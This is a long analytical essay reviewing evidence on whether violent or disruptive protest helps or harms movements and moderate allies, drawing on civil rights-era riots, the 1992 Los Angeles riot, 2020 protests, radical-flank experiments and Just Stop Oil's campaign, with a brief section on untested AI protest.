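A larger problem is that gaining funding is not the same as changing policy, as Chenoweth and Schock argue. Money can also change an organisation's goals. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis 2019) links an earlier change in the NAACP's agenda to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. A moderate group that receives more money because donors fear radicals may also become more cautious.

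Haines also looked at legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two major laws on poverty and education during what he called "an unprecedented racial crisis". These laws met longstanding demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so he counted them as gains that radicals had brought to moderates.

The Voting Rights Act became law on 6 August 1965, five days before the Watts riot began in Los Angeles, and most of the decade's large riots came later. Those riots cannot explain the Act or the civil rights laws before it. Sit-ins and marches explain these laws better, perhaps together with smaller riots and the fear of worse ones. If so, the movement's record is stronger evidence for disruptive tactics than for violence.

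### How the news covered peaceful and violent protest

Few voters see a protest in person, so most learn about it from the news. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) argues that activists can influence what the news covers through their choice of tactics. In this account, peaceful protesters gain most when the police attack them, because the violence attracts reporters and the coverage stays sympathetic to them. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers.

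Laurie Pritchett, the police chief in Albany, Georgia, deliberately held his officers back. When some protesters threw bricks and bottles in July 1962, the New York Times reported it on the front page. King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

To test the argument, Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers between 1960 and 1972, about 400,000 pages of congressional debate, and polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share naming civil rights rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, but soon fell. Concern about "social control", a category that combined crime and riots, stayed in single digits until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached 41 percent in August 1967.

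Wasow then checked whether the protests or the headlines and speeches came first. Peaceful protests predicted more headlines and speeches about civil rights the next day, while violent protests predicted more about riots. Wasow also ran 18 tests of the opposite pairings, such as peaceful protests predicting talk of riots, and only one was significant.

The evidence on public opinion is weaker. Peaceful protest predicted later concern about civil rights, but violent protest did not significantly predict later concern about social control. Wasow suggests that monthly data may be too coarse to show whether the violence or the concern came first. That is possible, especially as there were no polls on the question between January and July 1968, when the worst riots took place. But the evidence linking riots to public opinion is then mainly that riots and concern about social control rose and fell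 together.

Wasow also compared the words in 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 Black-led protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful events, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about events where protesters used violence. Articles still tended to discuss rights when the police attacked peaceful protesters, but they tended to discuss riots when protesters were violent and the police were restrained.

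*Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* reports interviews in which some Black Lives Matter supporters accepted that riots damage a movement's image but considered them necessary because the media would otherwise ignore the movement. Wasow's data partly support this view. Violence by protesters brought more and longer articles, placed closer to the front page, even after Wasow adjusted for police violence. But much of that attention went to the riots themselves, and polls from 1963 show that a mostly peaceful movement could also get the whole country's attention.

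### Did riots cost the Democrats votes?

Wasow measured votes by county and treated a county as exposed to protest if one had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. The main comparisons followed the same counties through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Other comparisons examined 137 violent protests in April 1968, after King's assassination. Many of the tests used only counties that were at least 90 percent white, so that the results would mostly reflect white voters.

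| Type of protest nearby | Method | Change in Democratic vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Peaceful | Same counties over three elections | +1.6 to +2.5 |
| Violent | Same counties over three elections | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Violent, April 1968 | Ordinary regression | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 |

Wasow's overall estimate for 1968 is that violent protests probably moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 percent towards the Republicans.

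Riots do not happen at random, so simple comparisons between places with and without them are hard to interpret. White voters near large cities might have been leaving the Democrats anyway because of rising crime or disputes over housing. Wasow matched counties on characteristics such as population and the share of Black residents, and adjusted for earlier votes. This removes many differences between counties, but not every difference in their underlying trends.

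Rain offers something closer to a lottery. People are less likely to gather in the street in bad weather, so a county that happened to be dry in the week after King's death was more likely to have a riot nearby. If dry counties then voted less Democratic in November, and rain could have influenced the vote only through the riots, the riots must be the cause. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

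effect of a riot = difference in votes between dry and wet counties ÷ difference in their chance of a riot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dry counties were 20 percentage points more likely to be near a riot and voted 1 point less Democratic. The estimated effect of a riot would be 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 points. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any error by five. If 0.4 of that 1 point had some other cause, the true effect would be 3 points.

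Wasow checked whether rain at other times in April 1968 also predicted the vote. Rain in the days before the assassination did not, nor did rain after 10 April, when few riots took place. This is good evidence against the simplest objection, that rainy places just vote differently.

### What else does rain affect?

The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has objected that rain affects too many things for this method to be safe. According to *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Mellon reviewed 185 studies and found 137 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Each is another way rain could have affected the result. Gelman adds that such studies undermine one another, because if many small causes all have large effects, nobody can study one of them in isolation.

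In April 1968, rain could have reduced both rioting and attendance at peaceful memorial marches. If the marches also influenced voters, Wasow's estimate of the riots' effect would include the effect of the marches. His checks on other weeks cannot rule this out, because the marches would have taken place in the same week as the riots.

A second difficulty is that neighbouring counties share the same weather. One storm can cover a whole region whose voters are already moving in the same political direction, so hundreds of wet counties may amount to only a few independent cases. In simulations in *Spurious Weather Effects*, standard tests found an effect of rain where none existed up to 99 percent of the time. Norwegian data showed a similar problem when the analysis used rain on days without an election to "explain" turnout. A commenter on *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), another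 post on Gelman's blog, defended rainfall studies by arguing that researchers can adjust for a place's usual rainfall. That helps with lasting differences between wet and dry places, but not with one storm that covers many counties.

Wasow's rainfall estimates also call for caution because they are three to five times as large as the ordinary estimates for the same riots. The gap could be legitimate, since the rainfall method measures the effect only in places where the weather decided whether a riot happened. But across political science, estimates of this kind tend to be most inflated when the instrument is weak, which suggests that the instrument often affects the outcome in other, unmeasured ways. The ordinary estimate of nearly 2 points is more believable than 6 or 8.

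Even a small effect could have mattered in 1968, when Richard Nixon narrowly defeated the Democrat Hubert Humphrey, the lead author of the Civil Rights Act. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times, assuming that King had lived and the 137 violent protests had not happened. Each simulation shifted about 1.96 points of the vote from Nixon to Humphrey in the exposed counties. Humphrey won about 75 percent of the simulated elections. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

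The 75 percent figure is not the probability that the riots decided the election, because the simulations varied the effect only slightly around 1.96 points and so leave out most of the doubt about whether that estimate is right. They also assume that every lost Democratic vote went to Nixon. Some may have gone to the segregationist third-party candidate George Wallace, and winning a vote back from Wallace would have reduced Nixon's lead by one vote instead of two. The riots may have given Nixon the presidency, but the evidence is not strong enough to state this as fact.

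### A riot that won local votes for schools

The political scientists Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found a different result in Los Angeles. In April 1992, a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. The riot that followed left 54 people dead and caused more than $1 billion in damage. About a month later, Californians voted on whether to borrow money for public schools and for universities. They had voted on a similar pair of measures in June 1990.

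Enos and colleagues compared the change in support for schools with the change in support for universities. They reasoned that voters associated public schools, but not universities, with poor Black neighbourhoods. If the riot made people more willing to help those neighbourhoods, support for schools should have risen more.

In the Los Angeles basin, the area around the riot, it rose by 4.9 percentage points more. The estimated gain was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, and was largest near where the riot began. The same calculation gave changes of less than one point in other large Californian counties, where people had seen the beating and trial on television but had no riot nearby.

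Much of the change probably came from new voters. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with 5,579 in the week before. Officials had extended the deadline because of the riot, so some of these people would have registered anyway. But those who registered after the riot included more Black residents, more Democrats and more people who lived near the riot. A survey under way at the time found no change in Black residents' views on education spending, which also suggests that the riot brought supporters to the polls more than it changed minds. The post-riot registrants whom the researchers could trace were still voting as regularly as other registrants in 2004.

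The comparison of schools with universities depends on only two elections, so nobody can check whether support for the two was already diverging. The study also reports that across Los Angeles County, support for schools rose only 0.3 points more than support for universities. If that figure is comparable with the one for the basin, voters farther from the riot must have moved in the opposite direction. The riot might then have increased support nearby and reduced it in the suburbs.

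Enos and colleagues also criticise earlier research on backlash because riots may occur where the majority is already turning against a minority. A conservative vote after a riot could then reflect the hostility that helped provoke the riot, rather than a reaction to it. Wasow's comparisons of the same counties over time reduce this problem but do not remove it.

### The protests of 2020

The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 were mostly peaceful, but some included violence. In *Protest movements involving limited violence can sometimes be effective*, Shuman, Hasan-Aslih and colleagues (2022) sorted American counties into those with no protests, those with only peaceful protests and those with both peaceful and violent ones. They combined these categories with three datasets on people's attitudes, covering 494, 43,924 and 180,480 people.

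Neither peaceful nor violent protests were associated with less prejudice against Black Americans. But conservatives in relatively liberal areas were more likely to support the movement's main policy goals if their county had seen both kinds of protest. In the University of Groningen's *Protest movements with limited violence can sometimes be effective* (2022), Shuman explains that disruption makes people willing to accept reforms so that their lives can return to normal, and that protests need to be somewhat disruptive but do not have to be violent.

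This resembles bargaining leverage over the public instead of the government. It would explain why people might support police reform without becoming less prejudiced. But the study compares people in different places. Violence was more likely in large cities, and conservatives there may differ from other conservatives in ways unrelated to protest. The finding also covers only one group of onlookers, so it does not show that violence raised support nationwide.

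Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios estimate that Black Lives Matter protests raised the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in the counties where they took place, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. They also used a Gallup survey of 85,106 adults, with responses collected daily from March to August 2020. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* reports that opinion first moved towards conservatives and the Democrats gained later.

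The estimate assumes that counties with and without protests would otherwise have followed similar paths. That is uncertain, because protests were more common in urban places, where politics may have been changing for other reasons. But surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly offer some support. Sloane, in *The Black Lives Matter Movement, but not COVID-19, Encouraged Voters Toward Biden*, describes University of Pennsylvania research finding that the protests made Americans more aware of discrimination, which encouraged them to vote for Joe Biden.

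Neither result isolates the effect of violence. In the best-known local case, protests and arson followed a police shooting in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020. Data for Progress' *Did Protests Harm Biden's Performance?* found that the unrest probably reduced Biden's vote share there, while protests had virtually no effect nationally. That analysis compared small neighbourhoods, so it could have missed an effect that spread across a whole county. Peaceful protest may have helped Biden in most places while violence hurt him in Kenosha.

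### Why the findings differ

Haines's and Wasow's findings differ partly because Haines studied donors while Wasow studied white voters. Black voters are a third group, and Wasow's focus on nearly all-white counties, though a sensible way to measure white backlash, would miss a rise in Black registration like the one in Los Angeles. Black Americans may also be less likely to turn against a movement because of its tactics. In a study described in PsyPost's *New study reveals how protest tactics impact public support*, tactics did not significantly change how legitimate or effective they considered Black Lives Matter.

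The outcome a study measures also matters, because a riot can bring both concessions and repression. Wasow cites research that linked the riots of the 1960s to higher welfare spending under some conditions, and other research that linked them to higher police spending. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which became law a week after King's death, combined a ban on housing discrimination with an anti-riot measure that conservatives had supported.

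The time elapsed after the unrest explains these differences less well. In 2020 the backlash came first and faded, but in 1968 white voters were still punishing the Democrats seven months after the riots. In Los Angeles, support for schools had risen within about a month. The number of riots may matter more than the time elapsed. More than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Enos and colleagues suggest that a single riot may attract sympathy while a long series provokes backlash. This is plausible, but three episodes are too few to test it.

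The most convincing explanation is that onlookers differed in how much they already sympathised. After the 1992 riot, 65 percent of Americans in one survey agreed that the violence had made it more urgent to address poverty. In another, 51 percent wanted more emphasis on social services and 37 percent wanted more on law and order. In August 1968, by contrast, 81 percent agreed that law and order had broken down. Although these surveys used different questions, the public mood had clearly changed. Gamson had similarly suggested that violence might work only when "public sentiment neutralizes the normal deviance of the action".

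Sympathy also affects how people respond to peaceful protest. Anderson and colleagues found that the nonviolent Poor People's Campaign lost the Democrats votes in the South, where white voters were least sympathetic to its aims. Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying the lessons of the 1960s directly to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the earlier riots were far more destructive.

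However, a sympathetic public does not make violence the better choice. The Los Angeles study compares a riot with no riot, so it cannot show whether a peaceful protest of the same size would have won at least as many votes for schools without the 54 deaths.

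## What do experiments show about how the public judges radicals and moderates?

In most experiments, people who read about radical tactics think worse of the group that uses them. Some experiments found that a moderate group gains a little support when people compare it with a radical one, though one replication found no gain. The effect on support for the cause itself varies from study to study.

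Researchers in these experiments randomly assign participants to read about different protests, so the tactics cannot be a response to a movement's success or failure. But participants react only to a few paragraphs on a screen.

### What radical tactics do to the group that uses them

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as vandalism or blocking a highway. In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. Participants also identified less with those movements, meaning they felt less similar to the activists.

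In the last three experiments, the researchers examined why. Participants judged extreme tactics immoral and felt less emotionally connected to the movement. Those who felt less connected also identified with it less and supported it less. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them one at a time, so the exact sequence is partly an assumption.

People reacted this way even to activists on their own side. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, a Stanford business school article with the same title as the study, Nittle (2021) reports, for example, that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals likewise became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked carloads of his supporters on their way to a campaign event.

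Activists may not expect this reaction. In a pilot study, Feinberg and colleagues questioned 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. According to Nittle, these activists thought such tactics would increase popular support for their causes.

Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a later experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Participants strongly preferred movements that used nonviolent tactics, mainly because they valued nonviolence for its own sake and less because they thought it worked better.

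If people object to violence on moral grounds, they may make exceptions when it seems justified. Willer told Nittle that protesters might keep their moral standing if they were fighting a repressive dictatorship. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, found that people were more willing to support violence if they read that the movement had tried nonviolence first and failed, though that does not mean they preferred violence to nonviolence.

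Comparing extreme with moderate protest doesn't show whether extreme protest drives supporters away or merely fails to attract them. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*. They found that nonviolent action raised support by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The estimate for violence was −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12. On average, violent movements may therefore miss out on support that nonviolence would have won more than they lose support they already have.

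### Do radicals make moderates look better?

Feinberg and colleagues studied how people judge a movement by its own tactics. Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, to test how reading about a radical group affects people's views of a moderate one.

Each participant read about two groups from the same movement. The description of the first, the flank group, had four versions, because the researchers varied two things independently:

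- **Agenda.** The group wanted either moderate or radical change.
- **Tactics.** The group used either moderate or radical methods.

Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. Any difference in how people rated that group, beyond chance, must have come from the version of the flank group they had read about first.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Depending on the version, the flank group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating (the moderate agenda) or an end to all human consumption of animals (the radical agenda). It used either peaceful marches and teach-ins (moderate tactics) or the mixture of obstruction, vandalism and calls for violence described earlier (radical tactics). The moderate group held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches.

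Participants rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale. Radical tactics lowered support for the flank group from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, so the flank group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

Whether a movement should welcome that trade-off depends on which group needs public support. If the moderates lobby legislators, their small gain might matter more than the radicals' larger loss. But 0.24 points is only 4 percent of the scale's range.

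The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change and used 100-point scales. Depending on the version, the flank group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. In the radical-tactics versions, its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and attacked employees' cars. These tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69.31 to 73.15, again about 4 percent of the scale. Willingness to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions rose from 48.88 to 53.13.

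The results fit a contrast effect. When the flank group used radical tactics, people rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, by 0.13 points in the first experiment and 4.2 in the second. They also identified more with the moderates, by 0.35 and 5.2 points respectively. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

#### Does it matter what the radicals want?

The gain may differ between flank groups with moderate agendas and those with radical agendas, which the average does not show. The table shows the level of support for the moderate group in each version.

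| Experiment and flank group's agenda | Flank uses moderate tactics | Flank uses radical tactics | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal rights, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 5.32 | +0.42 |
| Animal rights, radical agenda | 5.12 | 5.17 | +0.05 |
| Climate, moderate agenda | 68.44 | 73.52 | +5.08 |
| Climate, radical agenda | 70.19 | 72.80 | +2.61 |

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics helped the moderates by 0.42 points when the flank group had a moderate agenda, but by only 0.05 when its agenda was radical too. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.064). In the climate experiment, the gain was about half as large when the agenda was radical, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.366).

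This could matter in practice, because most real radical flanks have both radical aims and radical methods. Radical tactics might add so little because radical aims already make the moderates seem reasonable by comparison. In the table, support for the moderates in the animal rights experiment was higher when the flank group had radical aims, at 5.12 compared with 4.90.

A movement deciding whether a fully radical flank would help it might therefore compare the version in which the flank group was radical in both respects with the one in which it was moderate in both. Support for the moderates was higher when the flank was radical, by 0.27 points in the animal rights experiment (5.17 compared with 4.90) and by 4.36 points in the climate experiment. These differences are close to the average gains from radical tactics, but they are less precise because each comparison uses only about half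 the participants.

Simpson and colleagues conclude that tactics drive the effect more than agendas do. They suggest that outsiders trust actions more than words, because a group can word its aims to make itself look good. That explanation is incomplete, because participants in the animal rights experiment evidently took the agenda seriously. A radical agenda lowered support for the flank group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss from radical tactics, yet it did not reliably help the moderates.

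#### Why the design favours contrast

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing people both groups within minutes of each other may have exaggerated the benefit to moderates. Someone who hears about a violent protest in March and a peaceful group in June may remember only that activists for this cause are dangerous, which would produce assimilation instead of contrast.

Even the climate experiment showed a hint of assimilation. People who read about radical tactics thought the moderates had more support from others, which probably made them more supportive themselves. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. The adjustment could be misleading, though, because people who like a group may assume that others like it too.

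The experiments also never tested a moderate group on its own, so the results show only that a radical second group helped the moderates more than a peaceful one did. A moderate group might prefer to have no second group competing for donors and attention.

### A similar experiment, and a failed replication

Dasch and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, but their two studies found different effects. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third a peaceful main group appeared beside a violent flank. The researchers compared groups only when the article described them in the same words.

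The first study, with 485 people in Britain, was about a university's plan to serve less environmentally friendly food. The second, with 455 Americans, was about a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Both studies measured support on a seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Britain | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peaceful main group beside a peaceful flank | 3.36 | 3.56 |
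| Peaceful main group beside a violent flank | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Violent flank beside a violent main group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Violent flank beside a peaceful main group | 1.86 | 1.91 |

In Britain, the moderates gained 0.76 points from the presence of a violent flank, while the radicals' loss from the contrast was too small to be statistically significant. In the United States, the radicals lost 0.79 points, and the moderates' gain of 0.27 could have been due to chance.

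The moderates gained less in the American study, where the two groups had split over tactics. The split might explain why the studies' results differed, but it should have increased the moderates' gain if knowing about a split helps people separate moderates from radicals. The studies also used different countries, causes and kinds of violence, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered.

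The moderates did gain significantly, by about half a point, among Americans who were especially sympathetic to environmental causes, but not among those who were less sympathetic. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), so it is weak evidence that moderates gain mainly among sympathisers.

Dasch and colleagues report that both effects appeared in both studies once they adjusted for each participant's attitude to the other group. This adjustment probably exaggerates the moderates' gain. Most people dislike a violent flank, so a participant who gives a violent flank the same rating that another gives a peaceful flank is probably friendlier to activists in general. The adjustment compares participants like these two, so the moderates would appear to gain even if the flank had no effect on them.

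*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a student project, repeated the main part of the British study and found almost no effect. Support for the moderates differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.86), compared with 0.50 in the original. Participants also identified with the moderates no more strongly when the flank was violent, although they clearly noticed the violence.

The replication had only 127 participants, all Americans, while the original sample was British and included more women and conservatives. The replication's margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, so an effect as large as 0.50 is doubtful in this population, but a small one is still possible. Simpson and colleagues found gains of about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, and a study would need roughly 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

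The evidence for a small positive radical flank effect therefore depends mainly on Simpson and colleagues' larger experiments. Dasch and colleagues' British study also found a positive effect, but its estimate is probably too large.

### Does the cause itself lose support?

In five of their six experiments, Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for the cause in either of their experiments, whether they asked about eating less meat or about climate policies. One possible reason is that their participants also read about a moderate group, which gave them a way to support the cause while rejecting the radicals.

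Recent climate experiments have also produced mixed results. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tested the effect of obstruction by giving 1,698 people in Germany a news report about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists demonstrated in a park, and in another they blocked the street next to it. Approval of their actions averaged 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the demonstration and 5.9 for the blockade, but support for their demands did not differ significantly.

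The blockade also had no significant effect on feelings about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, so this test of radical flank effects on a real organisation found neither contrast nor assimilation. Germans had already seen years of news about these activists, so one more article may have been too little to change their minds. Simpson and colleagues used invented groups that nobody had an opinion about beforehand, which may have made an effect easier to find.

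Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. In both, participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of those who held a peaceful rally. In the British experiment, the extreme protest also left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shop. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that such tactics reduce support for climate policies as well as for the movement.

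#### Attention changes the calculation

Most of these experiments compare people who read about a radical protest with people who read about a moderate one. Outside experiments, far fewer people hear about a peaceful march than about a radical protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments remove this difference by making everyone read about a protest. Even if an article about a blockade wins less support per reader, it may win more in total because it has more readers.

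The objection holds only if reading about the blockade increases support for the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read about a march and 10,000 read about a blockade. If the march gains one supporter for every 100 readers and the blockade gains one for every 200, the march gains 10 supporters and the blockade gains 50. But if the blockade loses one supporter for every 200 readers, the movement loses 50, and a larger audience would increase the loss.

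To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need to include people who read nothing about protest. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, did this with 100 real British news articles, chosen at random but weighted towards those with more readers. The researchers compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. Their preliminary results were:

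- The share who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems was 13 points higher among readers, from a baseline of 13 percent.
- The share who supported environmental policies was 3 points higher, from 47 percent.
- The share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points lower, from 54 percent.
- Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

The rise in policy support is encouraging for disruptive activists, especially because the articles were real. However, participants answered right after reading, and the policies were not necessarily the ones the protesters were demanding. Support for the protesters' own demands may not rise in the same way. The University of Copenhagen (2025) describes other research by Clara Vandeweerdt, in which people who saw activists block a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark became more likely to support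 the motorways. People who saw coverage of disruptive protests generally ranked climate change as a more important problem, but some became less willing to support the activists' demands.

Studies may disagree partly because a protest can remind people that a problem matters and still put them off the protesters' solution. A movement that mainly needs attention might accept that loss of support, but one that already has attention and needs votes for a particular bill has less reason to.

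### What the experiments leave out

Experimenters usually describe protests neutrally, whereas newspapers and social media often condemn them. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) criticizes radical flank experiments for this difference and tests how people respond to neutral and negative reports of the same activism. If hostile coverage makes radicals look worse, it could increase their contrast with moderates, but it could also turn readers against the whole movement.

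In the experiments, each group had its own name and a clear description. Simpson and colleagues make two predictions that they did not test. They expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same, and to grow if moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

People may confuse the groups even when opponents don't encourage them to. In Joly and colleagues' experiment, 23 percent of those who read about the demonstration in the park later said that the activists had blocked the street. They had probably heard about so many blockades that they expected one. Radicals' reputation could hurt a peaceful group in the same way.

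The experiments offer little sign that repression backfires. A third version of Joly and colleagues' news report, in which a driver attacked the activists blocking the road, won the activists no extra support. Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, told 1,132 Germans that the government had treated Last Generation, a group known for road blockades, either strictly or leniently. Participants then decided how much of a possible €100 prize they would donate to the group.

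Strict treatment did not increase donations, even among people who wanted stronger climate policies. Donations were high among the few participants who thought the government's response was both strict and inappropriate. This supports the idea that repression backfires only when the public thinks the victims did not deserve it. Neither experiment described anything as severe as police firing on a crowd, and neither can show how many activists a real prison sentence would deter.

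Participants in these studies had no reason to fear that the radicals would hurt them. Real violence could make people angrier at the whole movement than a description does. It might also make officials more willing to bargain, which a survey of the public would not detect. A questionnaire about willingness to attend a march cannot show how many people would stay home because they expected trouble.

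Participants in experiments usually answer within minutes, while campaigns last for years. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests could worsen attitudes in the short term, but it cites the group's later research, which suggests that the backlash fades. The benefit to moderates might fade as well. Surveys before and after real climate protests can follow opinion for longer, but with less control over who hears about the protests.

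### No direct test of AI protest

There appears to be no published experiment on how the public judges radical and moderate AI groups. Experiments on AI campaigning have mainly tested messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026. The researchers asked 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also tested messages about AI risk, with 1,063 respondents.

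These studies can help a group choose what to say, but they cannot show whether a blockade of an AI company's office would make a moderate group look more reasonable. Findings about climate protest also may not apply to AI protest. Nylund suggests that people who dislike climate protesters still support climate action because they already see climate change as urgent. Fewer people may have settled views about AI policy, and many may not be able to tell AI campaign groups apart, which could make guilt by association more likely.

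A direct test would be fairly simple. All participants would read the same description of a moderate AI group. Some would also read about a second group, either peaceful or radical, and the rest would read only the first description. Researchers could ask participants about AI legislation as well as the groups, and ask them again a few weeks later.

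## Did disruptive climate protest help or hurt its cause?

The British group Just Stop Oil won enormous publicity, and several of its members went to prison for years, but there is little sign that it changed public opinion on climate policy in either direction. Britain later stopped issuing new oil and gas licences, as the group had demanded, though it is doubtful how much the protests had to do with this.

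Just Stop Oil began in 2022 with the narrow demand that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. A small number of activists blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. They damaged some property but did not attack people. Researchers surveyed the public during the campaign, so its effects are easier to study than those of most movements.

### Did a motorway blockade help Friends of the Earth?

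From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied whether the blockade had changed people's views of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, and published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people before the blockade and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after it.

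| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

The gains for Friends of the Earth were about 1 percent of the range of a seven-point scale. The share of people who said they supported the group rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

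These changes do not measure the blockade's effect, because there was no control group of people who lived through the same fortnight without hearing about it. The UN climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November, and news about it could have increased support for any environmental group. If the conference alone would have raised support for Friends of the Earth by 2 percentage points, the blockade added only 0.6. Social Change Lab accepts that COP27 could explain the overall rise.

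The stronger evidence is that respondents whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.14 points more identification and 0.09 points more support, both statistically significant. But awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that this rise increased support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points, a third of an already tiny change.

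Even this link may not be causal, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the blockade and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that if conference news were responsible, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil should have been associated with growing support for climate policies, and it was not. The estimated association was slightly negative, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the questionnaire also described the two groups together, which could have produced the same contrast effect as in experiments.

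Another objection is that the survey may not have measured awareness accurately. After the blockade, 92 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87 percent. But people like to seem well informed, and around 60 percent also claimed to know of organisations that the researchers had made up. Exaggeration would not matter much if it stayed constant, because the researchers tracked changes in each person's answers. But someone who had become keener to look environmentally aware might report more awareness of Just Stop Oil and more support for Friends of the Earth without having changed their mind about either group.

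*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment, with a control group, that tested how 8,001 people reacted to a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. Any positive radical flank effect from the M25 blockade was therefore probably very small.

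### What did the publicity achieve?

Critics often call disruptive protest counterproductive without saying what it harms. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, separate effects on public opinion from effects on policy, and effects on a movement's demand from effects on the movement itself. They reached a different conclusion for each combination:

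| | Effect on the demand | Effect on the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Did not turn people against net zero policies | Unclear, though the group itself was very unpopular |
| Public policy | Did not turn policymakers against net zero | Possibly contributed to repression |

(Net zero policies aim to cut Britain's greenhouse gas emissions until any that remain are balanced by removals.)

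Between March 2022 and March 2025, British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil considerably more often than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that had moved away from disruption. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but the march received less coverage than that month's small disruptive actions.

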